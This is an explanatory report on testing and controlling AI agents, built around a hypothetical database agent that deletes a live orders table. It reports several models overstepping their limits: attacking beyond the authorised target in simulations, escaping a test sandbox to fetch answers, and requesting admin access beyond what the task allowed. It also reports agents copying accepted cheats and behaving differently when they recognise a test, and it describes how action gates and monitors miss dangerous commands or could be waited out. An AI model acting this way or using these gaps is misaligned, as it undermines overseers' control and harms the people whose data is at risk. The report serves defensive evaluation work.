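Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

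Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but they gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on who ran the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra did worse, at 32% against 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt by itself. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra also wrote that its tool results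 were fabricated. They were, and it might have behaved differently with real ones. Even so, a company that had read only OpenAI's result would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that had read only AISI's.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model has said that it thinks the environment is simulated. The July incident makes this hard to dispute, because Mythos 5 called its target simulated and was wrong. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the model has recognised the test, and the 3/n bound doesn't account for this. If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even three million clean tests that it recognised can't show how it will behave when it thinks the work is real.

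### Agents were least safe on their first task

Tests can also measure an agent at an unrepresentative moment. Most safety benchmarks present a harmful request at the start of a blank session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) examines whether an agent responds differently to the same request after doing some ordinary work.

Sun and colleagues built 16 simulated workplaces, including a bank account, an email system and a database, each with three to eight tools. They wrote 400 threats, in which a user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as commit fraud or violate somebody's privacy. They tested each threat at eight depths, meaning after the agent had completed 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read each session and judged whether the agent had done, or intended to do, something harmful. The safety rate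 is the share of threats for which it had not. They ran everything three times on seven models with downloadable weights.

| Model | First task | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks | After 20 tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 56.3% | 57.8% | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 61.9% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 28.4 |
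| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 65.7% | 67.4% | 14.3 |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 13.2 |
| Gemma4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 8.9 |

Every model was safer on its twenty-first task than on its first. Llama-3.1-8B made almost two-thirds of its gain after a single ordinary task. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as steady, although several models became slightly less safe at some points. The models that started safest gained least, partly because they had less room to improve.

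This result is worrying because the agent is most likely to comply with a harmful request at the start of a session, when a monitor knows least about it. A benchmark that always starts with the harmful request therefore measures these models at their worst, and a company that tests its agent only late in long sessions would miss the most dangerous moment.

### What causes the improvement

To look for an explanation, Sun and colleagues recorded each model's internal activity as it began to answer a harmful request, reduced this to two dimensions, and found that a straight line separated the safe outcomes from the unsafe ones with more than 90% accuracy. The same requests moved to the safe side of the line as the number of earlier tasks rose. This shows that the outcome is largely predictable before the agent has written more than a word. It does less to explain why agents become safer, because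 if the line predicts outcomes and more outcomes are safe, more requests have to fall on the safe side.

The experiments that altered the history are more informative. Some kept the ordinary requests but replaced the agent's real work with short agreeable replies, random text or nothing, and safety still improved for every model by the end of 20 tasks. Others kept the agent's work and replaced the requests. Compared with an empty history, the requests alone raised the safety rate by 17 points on average, while the agent's work alone raised it by 8.

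Sun and colleagues suggest that a run of ordinary requests activates an "agent persona" that makes the model more cautious. Nobody has tested this directly, and some of their results don't fit it well. Qwen3.5-9B became safer after 20 rounds of nonsense (77%) than after 20 real tasks (67%), and Qwen3-30B became less safe after 20 empty rounds, falling from 60% to 50%. Requests seem to matter in most of these models, but the mechanism probably isn't the same in all of them.

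### Warming an agent up

The practical advice is to give an agent a warm-up, as Sun and colleagues call it, by having it complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it meets anything dangerous and keeping those tasks in its history. They tested this on two safety benchmarks built by other researchers. After 20 tasks, safety rose by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm, which contains openly harmful requests, and 8 points on Agent Safety Bench, where the harm is often less obvious.

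An agent can become safer just by becoming less useful, so the experiments also measured how well the agents still used their tools. After a real warm-up, scores on two benchmarks of tool use changed by between −4 and +8 points. Faked replies did more damage. After a history of short, agreeable answers, Llama-3.1-8B's score on one benchmark fell from 78% to 50%, apparently because it had learned from the history that it could answer without using tools. This may explain some of the safety gained from faked histories, since an agent that doesn't use its tools can't do much harm. It doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.3-70B, which became much safer with the same faked replies and lost only 2 points.

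The alternatives tested worked less well. A safety instruction at the start of the session made agents safer at every depth, but the gap between the first task and later ones remained. Examples of refusals in the history sometimes made agents refuse legitimate work. Additional safety training made Qwen3-4B much safer, but its score on multi-step tasks fell from 64% to 17%.

A warm-up takes little enough effort to be worth trying, and a company could presumably record one and load it at the start of every session. But it still leaves a lot of risk. After 20 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 42% of the threats, and even the best model failed on about 8%.

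The evidence also comes from fairly small models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models, partly because of cost and partly because those models' outside filters would have confused the results. The gap was smallest in the safest model, so it may be smaller still in stronger ones. An AI judge made all the decisions, counting harmful intentions as well as harmful actions.

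The study's biggest limitation for the database agent is that in all 400 threats, a user asked for the harm. A safe agent had to recognise a bad request and decline it. The engineer's request to clear out old test data was reasonable, so the agent had nothing to refuse. A warm-up might make an agent more careful in general, including about which table it deletes, but this study didn't measure that.

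### Long sessions can make agents less safe

Other experiments found that more history can weaken an agent's refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks from AgentHarm and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of a word). As the filler grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% without filler, but the paper gives its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in one place and about half the original rate in another. By then Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals did not lead to more successful harm.

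The order of events may explain much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues, who put the harmful request after the ordinary work. In these tests, Hadeliya and colleagues put the harmful task first and followed it with filler, which was random text rather than completed work. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar effect in models that handle both images and text. The more tool calls an agent made after receiving a harmful request, the more often it failed to refuse, and repeating the request before the final answer helped. Agents may be better at refusing a request they have just read.

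Hadeliya and colleagues also noticed that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had started work. These count as refusals in a benchmark, but they come too late if a single action, such as deleting a table, has already done the damage.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a different problem in long tasks. The further Mythos 5 got into its task, the more likely it was to answer that the person it was attacking was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The task involved hours of failed attempts at one difficult challenge, which is very different from 20 small successes.

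The content of an agent's history can matter more than its length. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had previously seen only an empty record. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A company that gives its agent transcripts of past work should therefore check them for shortcuts first and remove any it finds.

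## Starting an agent with few privileges and adding more

An agent that has passed every test may still delete the wrong table in the live database. Staged privilege limits the damage from that first mistake, even if nobody notices it, because a new agent doesn't yet have the permissions to do worse. KnowBe4 placed restrictions on new staff for the same reason. In the American study, by contrast, more than half of the saboteurs had received administrator access when they joined.

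The method builds on least privilege, a long-established security principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires.

### What the database agent could do at each stage

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the 9:04 command would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Run any command on a restored copy of the database | Deleted a copy of the orders |
| Read-only access | Read the live tables | Failed, because the agent had no permission to delete |
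| Reversible changes | Move live tables to a holding area for 30 days | Hidden the orders until an engineer restored them |
| Consequential changes | Delete live tables permanently | Deleted the real orders |

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, written by six agencies, recommends a phased deployment of this kind, with a way to withdraw access after failures. It also recommends giving the agent credentials that expire when a job is finished, and extra credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. The system should check permissions at every request, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was valid only when the agent started.

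A narrow permission would have protected the orders table better than expiring credentials. If the agent could have deleted only three named test tables, the 9:04 command would have failed. Expiry on its own wouldn't have stopped it, because a ten-minute password still works four minutes after it was issued. Expiry mainly prevents later misuse, for example by somebody who finds an old password in a file.

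Even in the early stages, an agent with read-only access to the database can leak the customer list if it can also send data out. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, note that a tool for reading files and a tool for reaching the network may each seem low-risk but can leak data when an agent combines them. A company therefore needs to restrict where a read-only agent can send what it reads.

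Isolation can fail too. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how OpenAI models escaped a test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. The models then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers, to find the solution to their test. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents that summer involving other developers' models. In one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked up answers through an internet connection left open by accident.

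OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its test, which measured the models' hacking ability. A database agent has less reason to look for a way out, but it could easily use one by accident. For example, the agent isn't isolated if the restored copy contains a working password for the live database.

### Why honest newcomers bear the cost

Restricting every newcomer also restricts those that would never do any harm. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to show when a community can't avoid this. It is about internet users, such as eBay traders and members of online support groups, who could escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name.

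In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 points, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and are replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up what any name has done before.

If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, which is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But a player who can freely change names can cheat and come back as an apparent newcomer, so newcomers must start at a disadvantage. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway.

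Let q be the chance that an established player cheats a newcomer. A newcomer ends up 2 points worse off each time this happens, and also misses the chance to earn an extra point by cheating other newcomers. Together these make being new cost q(2 − α) points on average. Cheating gains 1 point now, and the cheat has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game next round to pay that cost. If mistakes are very rare, cheating stops being profitable when:

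(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, q has to be about 58%. The dues then waste about 5% of what the players could earn by always cooperating. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers are subject to the dues too, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats with new names.

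Friedman and Resnick also found that slow starts, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, are less efficient than dues, because dues pass value from newcomers to established players while a slow start wastes it. Entry fees are another option, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest players. They preferred to have an intermediary issue each person only one identifier per community and keep their real name private.

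The theory applies only partly to agents. It assumes that players weigh what they would gain by cheating against what they would lose by starting again, so it has little bearing on an agent that deletes a table by mistake. Its point about identity is more relevant, because an operator who gives a misbehaving agent a new account also hides its record. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and refusing access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. Whether that identity should be permanent is less settled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for one task.

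### How long a clean record must be

A company also needs a rule for deciding when to promote an agent to the next stage. Let p be the chance that an action fails. Suppose the company knows nothing about p at first and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean actions, it should give each value a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that an agent with that failure rate would have produced a clean record. Averaging p with these weights gives:

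chance that the next action fails = 1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The chance is one half before the agent has done anything and falls to 1% after 98 clean actions.

If a failure costs L dollars and each action is worth v dollars, promoting an agent with n clean actions pays off on average when L / (n + 2) is no more than v. The agent therefore needs at least L/v − 2 clean actions. If a failure costs $1,000,000 and each action is worth $100, it needs 9,998, which takes about 200 days at 50 actions a day.

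Reducing the cost of a failure shortens the wait proportionally. If the holding area reduces the cost of a wrong deletion to $10,000, the agent needs only 98 clean actions, or about two days' work. A company in a hurry would usually do better to make the action reversible than to spend months collecting evidence that it is safe.

The figure of 9,998 also depends on the starting assumption that the agent's first action has a 50% chance of failing. Few companies would install an agent if they believed that. A company could also count the good record of other copies of the agent's model. Treating that record as 5,000 clean actions would halve the wait, though the right number is a guess. A more cautious company could use the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 3/n, instead of the average, and would then need 30,000 clean actions.

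### Each new privilege brings another first action

The formula treats all n actions as the same kind of trial, but 9,998 clean reads are almost no evidence about how an agent will delete tables. If only deletions count, n is still zero when the company first grants permission to delete, and the estimated chance of failure is back to one half.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades successfully with simulated money. Its record may show that it can construct a strategy and stay within limits. That record is weaker evidence of how it would perform in live trading, where its own orders can move the price and losses can be irreversible.

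One solution is to let the agent practise the same decision while somebody else controls the consequences. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), the agent has a separate record for each skill. It first observes, then drafts in isolation, then submits outputs for a person to approve, and finally acts alone. The database agent could earn permission to delete tables by proposing deletions for an engineer to approve, since each proposal tests the judgement the agent will need when it acts alone.

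After the observation stage, Weber and Taneja's rule allows promotion only if the rate of human corrections is low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. A person must also authorise the promotion, and where a reliable scoring program exists, enough of the agent's work must pass it. If corrections later become too frequent, the system demotes the agent automatically.

As written, the requirement to improve would block an agent that had never needed a correction, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious problem, that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring reviewers with occasional planted checks. Their small pilot used an AI judge to score written answers, so it didn't test whether the promotion rule prevents harm.

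### When the record goes out of date

A new model may invalidate the whole record. If the company changes the model every three months and resets the count each time, an agent taking 50 actions a day will complete only about 4,500 actions between resets and never reach 9,998. If the company doesn't reset the count, it may let a model that has never worked there delete tables.

Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant of access should list the changes under which it stays valid. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. Relevant changes include a new model, a new tool, web page material stored in the agent's memory, and a new phase of the task. When a coding agent moves from testing code to publishing it, the agent and its tools may stay the same, but its next action has much larger consequences.

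*Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of coding agents, is less strict and automatically demotes an agent when its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. This could work for gradual harm, but the first bad result from a new database agent might be the deleted orders table. Suspending access when the model changes is safer, although it interrupts work even when the new model is harmless.

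Demotion rules can also miss a slow decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) examines a rule that combines an agent's trust, stability and risk into one score and lowers the agent's access only when the score drops sharply from one interval to the next. If the score falls a little each time, the agent keeps its access level no matter how low the score gets. A minimum score for each access level would fix this.

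Even an agent with an up-to-date record may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and Sun and colleagues found in experiments that agents were least safe on their first task. A company could start every session with read-only access, even for an agent it gave more privileges months ago. Nobody has tested this combination, but the only drawback would be a short delay.

### An agent that waits for access

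An agent that has a harmful aim and understands the promotion rule can complete 9,998 harmless actions and cause harm on the next one. Prompt injection is even easier for an attacker, because the agent can earn its promotion without any harmful aim before it reads the attacker's instruction.

Zhang and Zhang conclude that a promotion rule provides a firm security limit only if some of the evidence is outside the agent's control. If the agent can produce all of the evidence itself, the company should assume that it can reach the highest access level, whatever level it has now. They propose setting a ceiling on access at the start. The agent's record can determine how much access it has up to that ceiling, but only a new decision by the user can allow more.

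The paper proves that an agent's effects stay below the ceiling if a monitor that the agent can't alter checks every protected action and never underestimates what an action can do. Avoiding underestimates is hard in a real database, because deleting one record can also delete records linked to it. The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence about how often such a system would fail or how much work it would interrupt.

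A company can set a tighter limit than the ceiling by requiring something the agent can't produce, such as an independent audit or a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang also recommend withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used recently. Otherwise, its access tends to grow to the ceiling and stay there. Withdrawing them reduces the damage from accidents but doesn't stop a patient attacker, who can earn the permissions again.

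### How users extend access in practice

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, its coding agent, users gave the agent more freedom over time. By default, users at the time had to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and intervening when something went wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise a long programming task, but not an irreversible action.

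This gradual increase resembles staged privilege, but it tracks the user's experience rather than a particular agent's record. A user with 750 sessions can give full automatic approval to a model released that day. Anthropic also found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so users did not obviously become more cautious when the model changed.

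The approval figures don't prove that experience makes people more trusting. People who complete 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and Anthropic notes that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

Among actions taken through Anthropic's public interface, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, though complex tasks aren't always more dangerous.

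### Lost work and skipped stages

Every restriction prevents some useful work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The company profits when people use agents more, but restricting a capable agent does lose useful work. An average success rate is weak evidence about rare disasters, however, so it isn't enough to decide how much access to give the database agent.

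Configuring access is also difficult. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". For the database agent, the safest permission would name each test table it may delete, but an engineer who identifies all those tables has already done much of the agent's job. A broader permission saves that work but puts the real orders at risk.

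The NIST draft considers several existing standards, including OAuth, which can give a program limited access on a user's behalf. These standards can enforce a permission once somebody has chosen it, but choosing it is harder. The draft was a request for comments, and the six agencies' guidance also leaves each organisation to decide when an agent has earned more access.

An agent given the configuration work may also try to use more access than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

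People under pressure often skip the restrictions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks in at least one session or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing everything.

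These figures cover individual programmers, and some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where little could go wrong. But companies are also tempted to give agents broad access. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems "to reduce friction", and reviews the agent's permissions only when it is first deployed. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments.

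A company is more likely to keep restrictions that don't get in the way of the work. The database agent could do its whole job without permission to delete anything permanently. It would move old tables to the holding area, and an ordinary program would empty the area after 30 days unless an engineer objected. The company would pay for some extra storage and have a month to notice that its orders were missing. A company can't undo sending a customer list to a stranger, so if an agent needs to send data outside the company, each message needs to be checked before it leaves.

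## Checking each action before it runs

An action gate can check that message, or any other action, before it takes effect. At 9:04 the gate would have checked one command, and the agent's lack of history would have made no difference.

### What a gate uses instead of a history

A gate checks whether an action breaks the company's rules, whether the user asked for it, and how much damage it could do. If an agent tries to delete a live database table, for example, this means checking whether the rules forbid deleting live tables, whether the engineer asked for this table to be deleted, and whether anybody could restore it. None of these checks depends on the agent's track record, although they may require detailed knowledge of the database.

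The gate can also have a long record of its own, because one gate can check thousands of agents and a company can test it before a new agent arrives. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five gates on actions that no agent had proposed. In one task, a landlord's notice announces a rent increase, and the agent has to change a standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Redirecting another payment to a stranger's account would use the same tool, so a gate that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish that change from the one the task requires.

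Sharma and colleagues offered each gate necessary and unnecessary actions at every stage of a task, then calculated how much unnecessary power it left open:

leakage = (weight of unneeded actions allowed) / (weight of all unneeded actions)

Reading something the task doesn't need has a weight of 1, while an irreversible action that affects somebody else or moves money has a weight of 27. A gate that blocks everything would have a perfect leakage score of zero, so the evaluation also measured the share of necessary actions each gate allowed. A strict gate can still be useful. Two of the gates had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with the slightly stricter one.

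### Fixed rules

The simplest check is a list of forbidden commands. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that block specific actions, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply even when the user has switched off the other permission checks. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, takes almost no compute, and can't be changed by anything the agent argues.

A rule that checks only the text of a command can miss harm, because the text may not reveal what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files. Each project has its own file of instructions for this command. In one project it deletes only temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code and its whole history. The text of the command is the same in both projects, so the rule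 gives the same result.

Wu and colleagues tested CARE, a rule-based gate that passes unclear cases to an AI model, on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead a coding agent to do harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. With CARE, 15.0% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any gate. In a second set of 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run. CARE made almost no difference on these tasks, with 69.6% ending in harm, compared with 71.6% without a gate.

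A rule can work better if it checks the state of the system instead of the wording of the command. "No agent may delete a table that received a new row in the past day" would have stopped the 9:04 deletion, however the agent had worded the command. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand, and it wouldn't protect a table of last year's orders, which no longer receives new rows.

### Rules that fire at the wrong step

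Text-based rules can catch most harmful runs without reliably identifying when the harm occurs. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested 847 rules on 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs by coding agents. The rules raised an alarm in 86% of the harmful runs and 78% of the harmless ones.

Felicia and colleagues measured the timing of alarms in the harmful runs that had set one off. In 23% of these runs, the rules raised their first alarm at the first harmful step or up to three steps later. Raising the alarm at a random step would have done so in 24%. On average, the first alarm came five steps before the first harmful step, because the rules matched ordinary code.

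An early false alarm doesn't necessarily prevent later harm. If a gate blocks a harmless command at 9:01, the agent can try something else, and the gate still has to block a harmful deletion at 9:04. Felicia and colleagues recorded only the first alarm in each run, so their results don't show whether the rules would also have flagged the harmful step.

An AI model that read each step in context did much better. It flagged 95% of the harmful runs and 5.6% of the harmless ones, and 89% of its detections came within the three-step window. Its advantage is less certain because, on a larger set of runs, it flagged 36.4% of the harmless ones, while the rules flagged only 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because nobody had used its source material to develop the rules. AI models wrote the runs in both sets.

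The three-step window is also too loose for harm done in a single action. If the agent deletes the orders table and then takes two more steps before the alarm, the benchmark still counts the alarm as early intervention. On the larger set, narrowing the window from three steps to one cut the model's timing score from 59% to 34%, and even the one-step window accepts an alarm one step after the harm. On the smaller set, the model's median alarm came at the first harmful step, so a gate that used these alarms could have blocked many of the harmful actions.

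### People approve almost everything

A person knows things that no rule contains, such as which database tables the company still uses, so Claude Code originally asked its user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. People may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

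Frequent approval requests also lead people to remove the safeguard. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff used Codex, the company's coding agent. A sizable minority had allowed every command that began with "python", as many Claude Code users had. One person had given Codex standing permission to launch itself with its checks off.

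### How "clean up old branches" passes through a gate

Both companies now let a second AI model check actions before they run, in place of a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and its documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code, on every plan.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", a request taken from Anthropic's incident log. The agent first searches the project's files for notes about which branches are still active. Searching can't change anything, so it is on a fixed list of safe tools, and auto mode allows it without further checks.

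The agent then updates a project file that lists the branches. Auto mode allows this too. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because programmers normally use version control, which records every change and lets them reverse it.

Next the agent issues a command that deletes all the matching branches from the team's shared server. Commands like this go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them. Its first stage is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the filter flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, looks for exceptions, and considers what the user has authorised.

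Here the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would block the command. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, such as deleting the local branches or asking the programmer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to take over.

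Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and its gate, Auto-review, checks only requests to act outside it. In an illustration that Trębacz and colleagues based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask its user in the other three.

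This avoids many interruptions, but it makes where the boundary is critical. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross the boundary. If a company put the live orders database inside the sandbox, the agent could delete a table without any review.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

Auto mode gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes everything else the agent has written. It also removes the results of those commands, including the contents of any files the agent has read.

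Anthropic removes the agent's own words because they might persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. An agent about to delete a branch may claim, deliberately or by mistake, that the user has already approved this or that the branch is certainly its own. Anthropic also removes the results because they may contain a prompt injection that could mislead the classifier. A separate program scans the results for injections and warns the agent about them.

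Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's words and the results made it perform worse on a set of dangerous actions. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

A drawback of the chosen arrangement is that the classifier can miss useful evidence, as in the database agent's case. At 9:02 the agent read some rows from the orders table that could have shown the orders were real, but the classifier would not have received them. It would not have received a note from the agent saying that the table held only test data, either. It would have had only the engineer's request to clear out old test data and a command to delete a table called "orders".

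A second monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could cover some of this gap. Anthropic regards the two as complementary, since the second can catch bad reasoning even when the action looks innocent, and the first can catch a bad action that the agent's reasoning doesn't reveal.

### How much 52 dangerous actions can show

In March Anthropic reported how auto mode had performed on three sets of actions:

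| Set of actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overeager actions are the most relevant to the database agent. They came from real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

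A false-negative rate of 17% means that auto mode missed about 9 of the 52. So small a sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Let p be the observed rate, n the number of cases and q the true rate. The observed rate would typically differ from q by about √(q(1 − q)/n), its standard error. The usual 95% range, called the Wilson interval, contains every value of q that satisfies:

|p − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

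The observed miss rate is p = 9/52, or 17.3%. The lowest true rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is about 9.4%. At that rate, the standard error would be 4.0 points, and 17.3% would be about 1.96 standard errors higher. The highest consistent rate is about 29.7%. Auto mode might therefore miss anywhere from one dangerous action in eleven to nearly one in three. The false-positive rate is much more certain, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

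The true false-negative rate could also be higher. Anthropic tuned the fast filter on the 52 cases and used them to compare designs, so the chosen design may work better on these cases than on new ones. The set also leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

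With the second stage, auto mode blocks far fewer harmless actions but lets more dangerous ones through. For an agent that takes 50 actions a day, the fast filter alone would block about four harmless ones daily, while both stages together would block one every five days. A company could rely on the fast filter alone for irreversible actions, use both stages for the rest, and accept the extra interruptions. The 8.5% figure covers all kinds of actions, though, and the filter may well block a larger share of harmless deletions.

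A blocked agent may also get a harmful action through by trying again. Sharma and colleagues found that leakage scores changed when they asked a gate the same questions again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that tried three times would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block. An operator should still treat repeated blocks as a warning.

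### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August Anthropic published a direct comparison between auto mode and human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, a permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

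The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not fall. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized, so some of the decline may reflect differences between testers.

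The higher figure fits the database agent best, because its harmful command came after only a few others. Even at that figure, the check would have missed about five out of six such commands.

Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped few additional commands in this study. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. This total is calculated from the two sets of decisions, and people might behave differently if they saw only the requests that a classifier had found doubtful.

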